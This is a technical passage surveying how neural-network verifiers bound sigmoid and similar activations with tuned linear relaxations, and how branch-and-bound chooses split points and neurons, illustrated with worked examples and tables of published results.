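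FROWN drops self-consistency because the lines that give the best lower limit for one neuron are rarely the best for its upper limit or for its neighbour. But optimising separate points of contact for every limit takes a lot of computation. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, the last hidden layer has 1,000 limits, and each depends on the lines of 2,500 earlier neurons, which makes 2.5 million pairs of lines for one layer. Lyu and colleagues saved time on wide networks by optimising neurons in groups.

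The optimisation problem is provably non-convex in general once a network has more than one hidden layer. Gradient steps may therefore end at a setting that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

Alpha-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced for ReLU, does this kind of tuning on graphics processors, which can update the parameters of many neurons in a single batched step. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains how the idea carries over to sigmoid. An unstable ReLU has only one adjustable line, the lower one, whereas both lines of a sigmoid are often adjustable. The method tunes the lower and upper output bounds separately, each with its own parameters. The α,β-CROWN verifier still worked this way in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that it used gradient ascent to optimise the limits of hidden neurons and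 the final bound jointly. As the limits tighten during a run, the permitted ranges for d change.

α,β-CROWN builds on the bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA. According to the library's *Bound Options* documentation page, it tunes only the last layer's bound by default and leaves the hidden neurons' limits unchanged. It also keeps the best result from the run, which protects against overshooting like that in the example. For very large models, the neurons in a layer can share one set of parameters, which saves memory but loosens the bounds slightly.

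### Gains over fixed lines

Lyu and colleagues compared FROWN with CROWN by certified radius. Their smaller networks classify measurements from an electric motor, and the larger ones classify CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how much FROWN increased the average radius over CROWN's in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Network | Gain with ReLU | Gain with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Motor data, 4 layers of 20 neurons | 11% | 39% |
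| Motor data, 8 layers of 20 neurons | 13% | 89% |
| Motor data, 12 layers of 20 neurons | 25% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 2,048 neurons | 4% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 1% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers of 2,048 neurons | 9% | 38% |

Sigmoid networks gained more than ReLU networks of the same size in every row, probably because more of their bounding lines are adjustable. The sigmoid networks' gains also grew with depth, as expected if looseness in early layers widens the intervals in later ones.

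The radii remained small. On the eight-layer CIFAR-10 sigmoid network, the average rose from 0.0024 to 0.0033. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale is 0.0039, so a ball of the improved size around an image still contains no other ordinary digital image. The comparison was also only with CROWN's fixed rule. VeriNet's rule gives better lines on lopsided intervals, so it might achieve some of the gain without any tuning.

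On the 12-layer motor network, Lyu and colleagues' linear program, which uses extra lines per neuron, enlarged the radius by 38 per cent and took 153 seconds per image, while FROWN enlarged it by 93 per cent and took 9 seconds. Here, the extra lines didn't make up for choosing them badly. Some of the linear-programming results are odd. On one MNIST sigmoid network, the radius was 23 per cent smaller than CROWN's, which is hard to explain by the relaxation itself. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the solver sometimes failed to converge and that the random choice of images added noise. Differences of a few per cent in their results therefore deserve little weight.

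A tighter bound matters in practice only if it crosses zero. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) tested alpha-CROWN on 100 MNIST images at a radius of 8/255, using a network with six layers of 500 sigmoid neurons. Before tuning, alpha-CROWN certified 27 images in a total of 16 seconds. Twenty gradient steps per bound raised the count to 33 and the total time to 3,185 seconds. On a tanh network of the same shape, the count rose from 10 to 20, with a similar increase in time. These runs used four processor cores. A graphics processor would presumably shorten them, but tuning would still multiply the work by the number of steps.

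### The slope as the parameter

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, proposed a method called alpha-sig, which tunes the slope of the line instead of its point of contact. To do this they needed a formula for the intercept in terms of the slope. Let α now be the slope of a sigmoid's tangent at d. Then

α = σ′(d) = e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))².

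Multiplying both sides by the denominator and dividing by e^(−d) gives

α(e^d + e^(−d) + 2) = 1.

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh d, is half of e^d + e^(−d), so this is the same as 2α(cosh d + 1) = 1. Solving for d gives two points of contact, c and −c, where

c = arcosh(1/(2α) − 1)

and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. Two points appear because the sigmoid has every slope below 1/4 once on each side of zero. The positive one belongs to the upper line and the negative one to the lower line, so the intercepts are

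upper: β = σ(c) − αc

lower: β = σ(−c) + αc.

In the example above, a slope of 0.15 gives 1/(2α) − 1 = 2.333, c = 1.491 and β = 0.593, which is the same line as before.

This agreement holds in general because the slope σ′(d) falls steadily from 1/4 towards zero as d grows from zero, so each slope belongs to exactly one positive point of contact. FROWN's range from p to u becomes a range of slopes from σ′(u) to σ′(p), which on [−2, 2] is 0.105 to 0.204. Both methods therefore choose from the same tangents, one by point of contact and the other by slope, and with the same intervals their best possible bounds are identical. Switching to slopes doesn't remove any local optima. For a network with one hidden layer and fixed intervals, neither version has bad local optima. For deeper networks, Chevalier and colleagues observe only that their runs converge to what appears to be the global maximum.

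This weakens their claim to novelty. They wrote in 2024 that there was "no explicitly optimizable, maximally tight linear relaxation strategy" for sigmoids, but FROWN had provided one in 2019. Their paper cites Lyu and colleagues only in passing, as part of α,β-CROWN. The formula for the intercept seems to be new, but it isn't obviously an advantage, because a method that stores d can compute both slope and intercept from simpler formulas, without the inverse hyperbolic cosine.

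The paper also misprints the test for when the upper line must be the chord. In the notation used here, the printed condition is

u − σ′(u)(u − l) ≤ l,

which compares inputs where function values are meant. Since σ′(u) is never more than 1/4, the left-hand side always exceeds l, and the test can never succeed. The correct condition is

σ(u) − σ′(u)(u − l) ≤ σ(l),

which rearranges to FROWN's k ≤ σ′(u). The printed test for the lower line has the same fault. The explanation that goes with the formulas describes the correct comparison, so this is probably a slip in the write-up, but anyone who implemented it literally could lose soundness. On [−4, 0.5], for instance, only the chord is suitable. The printed test would reject it and admit the tangent at 0.5, whose height at −4 is −0.435, far below the curve.

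The chord also needs its own intercept. On [−4, 0.5] its slope is 0.134 and its intercept is 0.555. Putting that slope into the tangent formula gives an intercept of 0.617, so the resulting line is valid but higher than necessary, because the parallel tangent touches the curve outside the interval.

### Alpha-sig against alpha-CROWN

Chevalier and colleagues tested alpha-sig on two sets of 30 randomly generated, untrained networks, each with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons. All the weights in one set had the same spread, while in the other set the spread shrank from one network to the next. They computed a lower bound on the sum of each network's outputs, with every input between −1 and 1. Alpha-sig and the method they compared it with each ran for 300 iterations.

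On the 40 networks with at least 50 neurons per layer, alpha-sig gave the tighter bound 36 times, but by at most 1.3 per cent. On the 20 networks with 5 or 10 neurons per layer, it gave the looser bound 14 times, and its bounds ranged from 33 per cent looser to 28 per cent tighter.

Alpha-sig's main disadvantage was its starting limits for each neuron, which it took from interval arithmetic and never tightened. Interval arithmetic assumes that a neuron's inputs can all take their worst values at once. Alpha-CROWN started from the tighter limits that auto_LiRPA computes. Chevalier and colleagues chose the weaker start to show how well their bounding lines worked without tighter limits. They attribute alpha-sig's weaker results on small networks with small weights to auto_LiRPA's better limits.

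The example σ(x) − 0.15x shows that optimising the lines can't make up for loose limits on the input. Suppose the verifier has only the interval [−4, 4] for the sigmoid's input, although x really stays between −2 and 2. The ideal tangent, at 1.491, is then not a valid upper bound, because it passes below the curve at −4. The best valid tangent touches at 1.540 and gives a bound of 0.609. With limits of −8 and 8, the best bound is 0.830, which is worse than the 0.635 that an untuned line gives with the correct interval. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) makes a related point about ReLU. If all that is known about a layer is an interval for each neuron, optimised lines already give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of its outputs, so the remaining looseness comes from the intervals.

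Wide intervals may also account for the near-ties on large networks. Where the weights had a standard deviation of 2.5, their average size was about 2. A second-layer neuron with 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, then gets an interval extending about 1,000 either side of its centre. On such an interval every good pair of lines is almost flat, close to the constants 0 and 1, so tuning them changes little. If so, we can't assume that the differences of around 1 per cent would be as small on trained networks, whose intervals can be much narrower. The experiment also measured only the size of the bounds and didn't try to prove any properties, so it can't show how often the difference would change a verdict.

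Alpha-sig was much faster:

| Neurons per layer | Alpha-CROWN | Alpha-sig | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.4 s | 0.10 s | 360 times |
| 100 | 37.9 s | 0.40 s | 95 times |
| 1,000 | 82.9 s | 9.98 s | 8 times |

Alpha-CROWN needed almost the same time for 5 neurons per layer as for 100, so most of those 37 seconds must be overhead that has little to do with the size of the network. The factor of 360 therefore reflects differences between the two programs more than differences between their lines. The factor of 8 on the largest networks is more informative, but it too compares a method that spends little computation on its limits with one that spends more. A fair test of the slope formula would give both methods the same limits. Chevalier and colleagues leave combining alpha-sig with auto_LiRPA's limits to future work.

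### Two numbers for the whole network

FROWN gives every line its own parameter, but *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tunes only two numbers for the whole network, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. For an upper tangent, the verifier starts with the tangent at d = s and multiplies d by ψ until the tangent is valid. On [−2, 2] with s = 0.5 and ψ = 1.5, it tries 0.5 and 0.75 before reaching 1.125, which is valid. In the 0.15x example this gives a bound of 0.617. Starting at 1.491 would give the exact answer on the first try.

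Neurons with different intervals get different tangents, even though they share s and ψ. SMAC, a general-purpose optimiser, chooses s and ψ afresh for each image. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to select the next pair to try. König and colleagues allowed 150 trials per image, and each trial recomputes the bounds of the whole network.

They report that the average lower bound improved by 25 per cent over 16 combinations of network and radius. That figure overstates the improvement for two reasons. First, it depends heavily on one case, a CIFAR-10 network whose average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5, which they count as a 184 per cent improvement. Without that case, the average is 14 per cent. Second, they divide each change by the new bound, which is smaller in magnitude than the old one when both are negative. Dividing by the old bound gives 65 per cent for that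 network and about 15 per cent overall. Most of the bounds stayed negative, and the number of verification queries certified rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600.

The baseline was CROWN with alpha-optimisation on the 12 sigmoid combinations but plain CROWN on the four tanh combinations, because the software did not yet offer tuning for tanh. Kern and colleagues' later experiment with tuned tanh lines suggests that it now does.

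Surprisingly, tuning two shared numbers beat an optimiser with separate parameters for each neuron. One possible explanation is auto_LiRPA's default setting, which may have tuned only the last layer's bound. If so, the baseline left the hidden neurons' limits as CROWN's fixed rule had set them. König and colleagues changed the lines in every backward pass, so their search could improve those limits too. They did not test this explanation. They suggest tuning their two numbers together with alpha-CROWN's own settings, such as the learning rate.

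### Any slope, shifted into place

The most direct successor to these methods is SLiR, the system that Kern and colleagues published in June 2026. It takes the slope as its parameter, as alpha-sig does, but finds the intercept without assuming that the line is a tangent. For an upper line with slope m, the intercept is

b(m) = the maximum of σ(x) − mx over l ≤ x ≤ u.

This is the smallest upward shift that puts the whole line above the curve, so any slope at all gives a sound line. For a sigmoid the maximum must be at l, at u, or at a point where σ′(x) = m. Those points satisfy

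σ(x) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m),

so the program evaluates at most four candidates and takes the largest. On [−4, 0.5] with the chord's slope, the largest value occurs at the endpoints and the result is the chord itself. SLiR therefore needs none of the case distinctions in FROWN's table, including the one that alpha-sig's paper misprints. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in alpha-CROWN. The same recipe extends to functions with no such formula, including GELU.

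Kern and colleagues proved that sound lines with slopes outside a certain range are pointless, because some line with a slope inside it is strictly closer to the curve at every interior point of the interval. For the upper line on [−2, 2], this range is again 0.105 to 0.204, so SLiR's tangents are the same as those of FROWN and alpha-sig. Lyu and colleagues had suggested that a wider choice of lines should give even tighter bounds, since backward passes without self-consistency can benefit from lines that fit the curve less closely on the interval. In Kern and colleagues' tests on other activation functions, widening the range lowered the number of verified properties by as many as seven in 100. The wider range may contain a better setting, but twenty gradient steps were evidently not enough to find it.

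On the MNIST sigmoid network, SLiR started from better lines than alpha-CROWN and certified 29 images before tuning, compared with alpha-CROWN's 27. After tuning, both certified 33, as one might expect since they search the same family of lines. SLiR took 4,966 seconds and alpha-CROWN took 3,185. On the tanh network, SLiR certified 16 images before tuning and alpha-CROWN certified 10. This gap was larger because alpha-CROWN's hand-written starting lines for tanh are sometimes poor. In one example from Kern and colleagues, those lines enclose an area of 7.48 when 4.54 is possible. After tuning, SLiR certified 21 images and alpha-CROWN certified 20.

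## Splitting a neuron's range and where to cut it

Tuning finds the best lines in a family, but even those are sometimes too loose to prove a property. An example is the network h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) from the discussion of fixed lines, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true minimum of h is 0.334, but the best separate lines for the two neurons give a lower bound of only 0.307. No setting of the tangents can therefore prove h > 0.32, and the verifier has to split a neuron's range.

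A verifier always splits a ReLU's input range at zero, but it can split a sigmoid's at any point p between the bounds l and u. It therefore has to choose p as well as the neuron. Both pieces of the sigmoid are still curved, so the verifier has to relax them even after the split.

### One split, step by step

Suppose the verifier cuts the second neuron's interval, [−2, 2], at p = −1.2. This creates two subproblems, one with z₂ in [−2, −1.2] and one with z₂ in [−1.2, 2]. Every input falls into at least one of them, so proving h > 0.32 in both proves it everywhere.

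The verifier then fits new lines to each piece. Only the upper line for σ(z₂) matters here, because h subtracts that neuron's output. Before the cut, this line was 0.2041z₂ + 0.5273. On [−1.2, 2], the new line is the tangent through the curve's left endpoint, 0.2301z₂ + 0.5076. The relaxed minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z₂ = 0 and the new line is 0.0197 lower, so the bound for this piece rises by 0.0197, to 0.327.

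On [−2, −1.2] the sigmoid is convex, so the upper line is the chord, 0.1403z₂ + 0.3999. The first neuron keeps its lower line, the tangent at −2. The backward pass then gives

h ≥ 0.595x₁ + 0.875x₂ + 1.904.

Over the whole square, the right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it is about 0.43. But z₂ is 0 at that corner, so the corner is on the wrong side of the cut. As with ReLU, plain bound propagation doesn't enforce the condition that defines the piece.

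Beta-CROWN's multipliers correct this, and they work for any cut. Shi, Jin and colleagues, in *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, an earlier draft of their paper on general nonlinearities, write out the terms. The verifier adds one of them to the lower bound, with β ≥ 0:

- β(z − p) in the piece where z ≤ p
- β(p − z) in the piece where z ≥ p

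As in the ReLU case, the term lifts the bound only on the wrong side of the cut, so the result stays valid. In the example, the term is β(z₂ + 1.2). With β = 0.875 it cancels the coefficient of x₂ and leaves

h ≥ 1.470x₁ + 2.954,

which is never below 1.48. Both pieces are now above 0.32, which proves the property.

Wang and colleagues show that the bound is a concave function of the multipliers if the lines stay fixed, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. They also note that when no point of the relaxed problem satisfies all the split conditions, increasing the multipliers raises the bound without limit. The verifier can then discard the subproblem.

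In the example, the left piece was already above 0.32 without its multiplier, but on real networks the multipliers made a clear difference. The draft tested four sigmoid networks for CIFAR-10 on 100 properties each, after removing those that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could refute. Tuned lines without splitting proved 126 of the 400 properties. Splitting without multipliers raised this to 169, and adding the multipliers raised it to 184. On three sine networks, the multipliers raised the count from 92 to 126 out of 300.

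### Which intervals to recompute

A cut on one neuron can narrow the range of others. In the left piece of the example, x₁ − x₂ is at most −1.2, so z₁ must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. A verifier that refitted the first neuron's line to this interval could raise the bound from 1.48 to 1.94, the true minimum in that piece.

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound system that Shi and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, gives up this improvement to save time. In each new subproblem, it updates only the interval of the neuron it has just split and keeps the others as they were before the first split. The old intervals are wider than necessary but remain valid, since a smaller set of inputs can't produce a larger range of values. Recomputing them would take a separate backward pass for each neuron in every subproblem, and GenBaB handles many subproblems at once on a GPU.

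Recomputing the limits also takes more computation, as it did in FROWN, because every hidden neuron's limits need their own slopes and multipliers. For L layers of d neurons, Wang and colleagues share slopes within each layer, so that the number of slopes grows as L²d instead of L²d². Tuning these extra slopes and multipliers can give beta-CROWN tighter bounds than a linear program that keeps its intervals fixed.

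In VeriNet, Henriksen recomputes the bounds only for layers after the cut neuron, because the neuron's new lines enter only those layers' formulas. In the example, this would leave z₁ at [−2, 2], since both neurons are in the same layer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) contrasts cutting a hidden neuron's range with cutting an input's range. Narrowing an input's range makes it easy to tighten the intervals in every layer, while cutting a hidden neuron's range may not tighten those in earlier layers.

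### How fast the error shrinks

The reduction in area between the two lines measures how much a cut improves the relaxation itself. The table uses the least-area lines and splits [−2, 2] into pieces of equal width.

| Pieces | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.009 |

The first cut, at zero, removes a quarter of the area, while each later doubling of the number of pieces removes about three quarters of what remains. The uncut interval is unusually favourable because the sigmoid is convex left of zero and concave right of it, so two sloping lines follow it fairly closely. On [0, 4], an equally wide interval where the sigmoid is only concave, the area is 0.559.

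Once every piece lies on one side of zero, a standard argument gives the rate. Let a piece run from a to b, with width w = b − a, and let e(z) be the height of the curve minus the height of its chord. This error is zero at both ends. Pick a point z between them and choose a constant c so that the function

e(t) − c(t − a)(b − t)

is also zero at t = z. The function then has three zeros, so by Rolle's theorem its second derivative is zero at some point ξ in the piece. The chord is straight and contributes nothing to the second derivative, which is therefore σ″(ξ) + 2c. Setting this to zero gives c = −σ″(ξ)/2, and so

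e(z) = −½ σ″(ξ)(z − a)(b − z).

The product (z − a)(b − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4. If M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, the chord is never further from the curve than

w²M/8.

For the sigmoid, σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). Its absolute value is largest at z = ±1.317, where σ = (3 ± √3)/6, which gives M = 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. On a one-sided piece, the verifier can use the chord as one line and the tangent parallel to it as the other. The vertical gap between them then equals the largest chord error, so the same formula bounds the gap.

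A gap below 0.001 requires w² to be at most 0.083, so each piece can be at most 0.288 wide, and covering [−2, 2] takes 14 pieces. A gap ten times smaller takes 44, because the number of pieces is inversely proportional to the square root of the gap. Lines need far fewer pieces than the boxes that Pulina and Tacchella used in 2010. A box's error is proportional to its width, so a gap of 0.001 would take 1,000 boxes.

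The area never reaches zero, but the bound on h can become exact if the minimum is at a point where the lines meet the curve. In the example, cutting the second neuron's range at 0 does this. The chord on [−2, 0] meets the curve at z₂ = 0, and so does the tangent at 0, which is a valid upper line on [0, 2]. With these lines, both pieces give 0.334, the true minimum.

However, the number of cases multiplies with each neuron that is cut. Cutting one neuron into 14 pieces gives 14 cases, cutting two gives 196, and cutting ten gives about 290 billion. Ten ReLUs give at most 1,024 cases, by the 2^N count in *Learning to Split* (2025). A ReLU also never needs a second cut, whereas a verifier may cut the same sigmoid many times.

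Branch-and-bound avoids most of this grid. It stops splitting a subproblem once its bound is positive, and it may never split neurons that have little effect on h. Even so, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search tree as growing exponentially, and verifiers tighten bounds after each split to slow that growth. A well-placed cut also slows it, because proving a subproblem early removes all the cases below it.

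### Choosing the cut in advance

The simplest rule is to cut at the midpoint of the interval. Shi and colleagues' earlier draft used a variant with two cuts, which divided the interval into three equal pieces. GenBaB instead looks for the single cut that leaves the least total area between the lines. For a candidate p, the *tightness loss* is

∫ₗᵖ (U₁(z) − L₁(z)) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(z) − L₂(z)) dz,

where U₁ and L₁ are the upper and lower lines for [l, p], and U₂ and L₂ are those for [p, u]. If the same number feeds several nonlinear functions, as happens in an LSTM, GenBaB adds up their losses, because one cut has to serve them all.

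The best cut can be far from the midpoint. Shi and colleagues give the example of a sine on [−2, 3], where the midpoint is 0.5 but the optimised cut is at 1.52, close to the peak at 1.57. This cut separates the rising part of the curve from the falling part, whereas a cut at 0.5 leaves the whole peak inside one piece. With least-area lines, moving the cut from 0.5 to 1.52 reduces the total area from about 2.85 to 1.79.

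GenBaB searches for p before verification, because searching during verification would add work to every split. It goes through pairs of limits between −5 and 5 in small steps, tries candidate cuts 0.01 apart for each pair, and stores the best one in a lookup table. When the verifier needs to cut a neuron, it uses the cut stored for the pair closest to the neuron's actual limits. If that cut isn't valid for the neuron's interval, GenBaB cuts at the midpoint instead. This would presumably happen with an interval such as [6, 9], which lies outside the table's range.

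The table for a function of one variable takes 4 MB. Functions of two variables, such as the products in LSTMs and transformers, have two pairs of limits. Shi and colleagues use a coarser step of 0.1 for them, but the table still takes 800 MB. The preparation time depends on which functions the network contains:

| Network type | Preparation time |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 49 s |
| Tanh | 55 s |
| GELU | 82 s |
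| Sine | 112 s |
| Vision transformer | 746 s |
| LSTM | 761 s |

Shi and colleagues call the time needed to build the table negligible because one table serves every property of a model. That is reasonable for their main experiments, which covered up to 100 images per network with a limit of 300 seconds per image. Someone checking a single property of a vision transformer would spend more than twice that limit building the table. For an ordinary sigmoid layer, though, the best cut depends only on l and u, not on the network's weights, so a tool could in principle reuse one table for every sigmoid network.

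### What the optimised cuts gain

Shi and colleagues also ran GenBaB with midpoint cuts, leaving everything else unchanged. The table adds up their CIFAR-10 results for each activation.

| Activation | Properties tested | Proved with midpoint cuts | Proved with optimised cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 300 | 169 | 186 |

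The optimised cuts helped most with GELU, probably because GELU bends sharply near zero and is almost straight a few units away. Cutting an interval such as [−1, 5] at its midpoint, 2, leaves most of the bend in one piece.

For sigmoid and tanh, the gain could have been due to chance. The midpoint is already a good place to cut a sigmoid. On [−2, 2], a cut at 0 leaves an area of 0.163 between the bounds, and the best cuts, at about −1.2 and 1.2, leave 0.151. The best cuts are off centre even though the curve is symmetric. A cut at 1.2 leaves a short piece with almost no error and a long piece that still contains the inflection point but is fitted well by two sloping lines.

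An off-centre first cut also helps when a second cut follows. Cutting at 1.2 and then at −1 leaves three pieces with a total area of 0.046, compared with 0.059 for three equal pieces. However, the earlier draft, which used three equal pieces, proved more properties on the sine networks than the final version did (126 against 117), though it did worse on the other three activations. Other changes to the program between the two versions may explain part of these differences.

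The tightness loss also ignores the property, a weakness that earlier sections found in every area-based rule. On [−2, 2] the cuts at −1.2 and 1.2 have equal losses, so the choice between them is arbitrary, yet it determines whether the verifier proves the property h > 0.32. The cut at −1.2 raises the bound to 0.327, which is enough. The cut at 1.2 leaves it at 0.307, because on [−2, 1.2] no valid upper line is lower at z₂ = 0 than the one the verifier already had. The cut at 0 has a larger loss than either but makes the bound exact. A table computed before the property is known can't distinguish these cases.

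### Cuts in VeriNet and in the 2023 framework

VeriNet cuts a sigmoid at the point where the output is halfway between its two end values:

σ(p) = (σ(l) + σ(u))/2.

This is the midpoint if the interval is symmetric about zero, and otherwise it is closer to zero, where the curve is steepest. The table compares the rules on two intervals, again using least-area lines.

| Rule | Cut on [−2, 2] | Area | Cut on [−0.5, 4] | Area |
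|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | – | 0.218 | – | 0.775 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0.163 | 1.75 | 0.149 |
| VeriNet | 0 | 0.163 | 0.75 | 0.277 |
| Smallest tightness loss | −1.2 or 1.2 | 0.151 | 1.64 | 0.147 |

On [−0.5, 4], VeriNet's cut leaves nearly twice the area that the midpoint cut does. VeriNet's cut gives the two pieces equal output ranges, which leaves nearly all of the long bend towards the flat end of the curve in the right-hand piece, and most of the error comes from that bend. Henriksen reports no comparison with other cutting rules, so it isn't clear how much the extra area affects the number of properties that VeriNet proves.

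VeriNet also enforces the split differently. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's z, both linear in the network's inputs. For the piece where z ≤ p, VeriNet adds a constraint to a linear program that the lower bound is at most p, which is true of every input in that piece. For the other piece, it requires the upper bound to be at least p. The linear programs stay small because their only variables are the network's inputs, but every subproblem needs its own calls to the solver. If the solver rules out a wrong class in one subproblem, VeriNet doesn't check that class again in the subproblems split from it.

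A split can fail to improve the bound even with VeriNet's cut and lines. Suppose the verifier cuts the second neuron's range in the example at 0, as VeriNet would. The least-area upper line on [0, 2] is the tangent at 1, which has a height of 0.534 at z₂ = 0, compared with 0.527 for the uncut interval's line. The bound in this piece therefore falls from 0.307 to 0.300, even though the piece is smaller and the total area has shrunk.

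Xiaoyong Xue and Meng Sun designed their 2023 branch-and-bound framework for sigmoid-like networks to keep the bounds from getting worse as the search goes deeper. As Xue (2024) describes it in *Verification Based Trustworthiness Assurance for Deep Neural Networks*, the method divides the activation into segments based on the parent problem's lines and on where the curve is convex or concave. It then computes an upper and a lower line for each segment. (A different Xue worked on *A Tale of Two Approximations*.) On [−2, 2], the natural cut points are the inflection point at 0 and the points ±0.917, where the parent's lines touch the curve. Unlike GenBaB's final version, the framework can produce more than two segments from one split.

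The parent's lines remain valid on every part of the interval, so a verifier that keeps them as candidates can always fall back on the old bound. Tuning offers similar protection, since the tangent at 0.917 is among the permitted upper lines on [0, 2]. If the gradient steps start from that tangent and the verifier keeps the best result, the bound can't end below 0.307. It reaches the exact value of 0.334 if the steps move the point of contact to 0.

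## Choosing which neuron or input to split

All the cuts so far in the example h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) were on the second neuron. Cutting the first neuron at 0 instead leaves the lower bound on h at 0.307, even though that neuron has seven times the weight. The first neuron's tuned line already touches the curve at the relaxed minimum, so the whole gap to the true minimum of 0.334 comes from the second neuron.

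A wasted split also adds work, because it leaves the verifier with two subproblems, at least one of them as hard as the original, and the verifier still has to make a useful split. *Learning to Split* gives an example in a small ReLU network. Splitting one neuron settles one of the two branches immediately, whereas splitting another only establishes that x₁ ≤ x₂ in one branch and x₁ ≥ x₂ in the other, and the verifier has to keep splitting both.

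Verifiers choose which neuron to split by ranking the neurons with a score that is quick to compute, called a *branching heuristic*. Trying every possible split and keeping the best would take far more computation. In a network with four layers of 500 neurons, the verifier would have to bound two pieces for each of 2,000 neurons, or 4,000 bound computations, to choose one split. A bad score can't make a proof wrong, but the verifier may reach its time limit before it finishes the proof.

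### The ReLU score and what it leaves out

The standard score for ReLU networks is BaBSR, from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Let w be the coefficient of ReLU(z) in the backward pass, b the neuron's bias, and s = u/(u − l) the slope of the chord. BaBSR uses a lower line parallel to the chord, so both lines have slope s. After a split, the slope is 1 on one side of zero and 0 on the other. The bias's contribution to the bound then changes by (1 − s)wb or −swb. The split also removes the chord's intercept, s|l|, which lowers the bound only when w is negative. The score is the absolute value of

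min((1 − s)wb, −swb) + s|l| · max(−w, 0).

In the ReLU example from the start, h = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) + 0.6, both biases are zero. The first neuron scores 0 and the second scores 0.5, so BaBSR picks the second, whose split proved the property.

One backward pass gives every w, and therefore every score. A single pass is enough because the scores ignore part of a split's effect. A new slope at one neuron also changes the coefficients in all the earlier layers, and computing those changes would take up to two more backward passes per neuron. BaBSR's designers kept only the bias and intercept terms because they observed that these usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar sizes.

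Later ReLU methods restored some of that computation. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), introduced in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons and then computes actual bounds for them. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two successive splits, but only near the top of the search tree. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, this gave average speed-ups of 15 to 24 per cent on six image networks and raised the number of properties proved from 411 to 413. The gains were larger in Marabou, a verifier whose default scores take less computation. On one benchmark, the number of solved problems rose from 30 to 47. The simulation adds a fixed amount of computation, so the solving time for an easy problem rose from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while the time for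 a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

### GenBaB's score

BaBSR's shortcut is riskier for a curved activation than for ReLU. For comparison, Shi and colleagues built a generalised version that refits the lines on each piece and measures the change in the constant term, ignoring the slopes. But splitting a sigmoid changes both slope and intercept, so a steeper line can have a much higher intercept without being any higher at the point where h is smallest.

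Their own score, Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS), keeps the slopes. It works in four steps:

1. During the initial verification, the backward pass for each neuron's limits also produces two linear functions of the input, one below z and one above it. GenBaB stores both.
2. For each candidate neuron and each piece of its interval, GenBaB fits new lines to the activation. Nothing between that activation and the output has changed, so the stored coefficients for those layers still apply.
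3. The result is a bound in terms of z. GenBaB replaces z with the stored lower function if its coefficient is positive and with the upper one if it is negative. This takes the bound straight to the input, past all the layers in between.
4. The usual formula, A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c, then gives an estimated bound for the piece. GenBaB uses these estimates to pick the neuron that promises the largest improvement.

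The estimate is rough because it uses functions stored before any split and ignores the condition that z lies on one side of the cut. GenBaB computes a proper bound, with multipliers for that condition, only after choosing the neuron.

The running example shows how much the slopes matter. Suppose the verifier has tuned its lines to get a bound of 0.307 and could split either neuron at 0. On each half, it bounds the curve with the chord on one side and the tangent at the midpoint on the other.

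| Neuron | Change in the constant (left half, right half) | Change in the bound at the input (left half, right half) |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.95, +1.20 | −0.33, 0.00 |
| Second | +0.03, −0.01 | +0.03, −0.01 |

Using the constants alone, the first neuron ranks far above the second, although splitting it is useless. When the slopes are included, the second neuron ranks higher. The negative values come from the untuned midpoint tangents. The shortcut to the input is exact here because this network has only one hidden layer, but it adds further error in deeper networks.

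### Results on CIFAR-10

Shi and colleagues tested the score on 12 fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained to resist small perturbations. The perturbation radius was 1/255, and each image had a time limit of 300 seconds on one graphics card. For each network, they used the first 100 images left after removing those that plain CROWN could certify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. In the table, "basic branching" means the generalised BaBSR with cuts at the midpoint, and the last column adds GenBaB's precomputed cutting points.

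| Network (layers × neurons) | No branching | Basic branching | With BBPS | With BBPS and chosen cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
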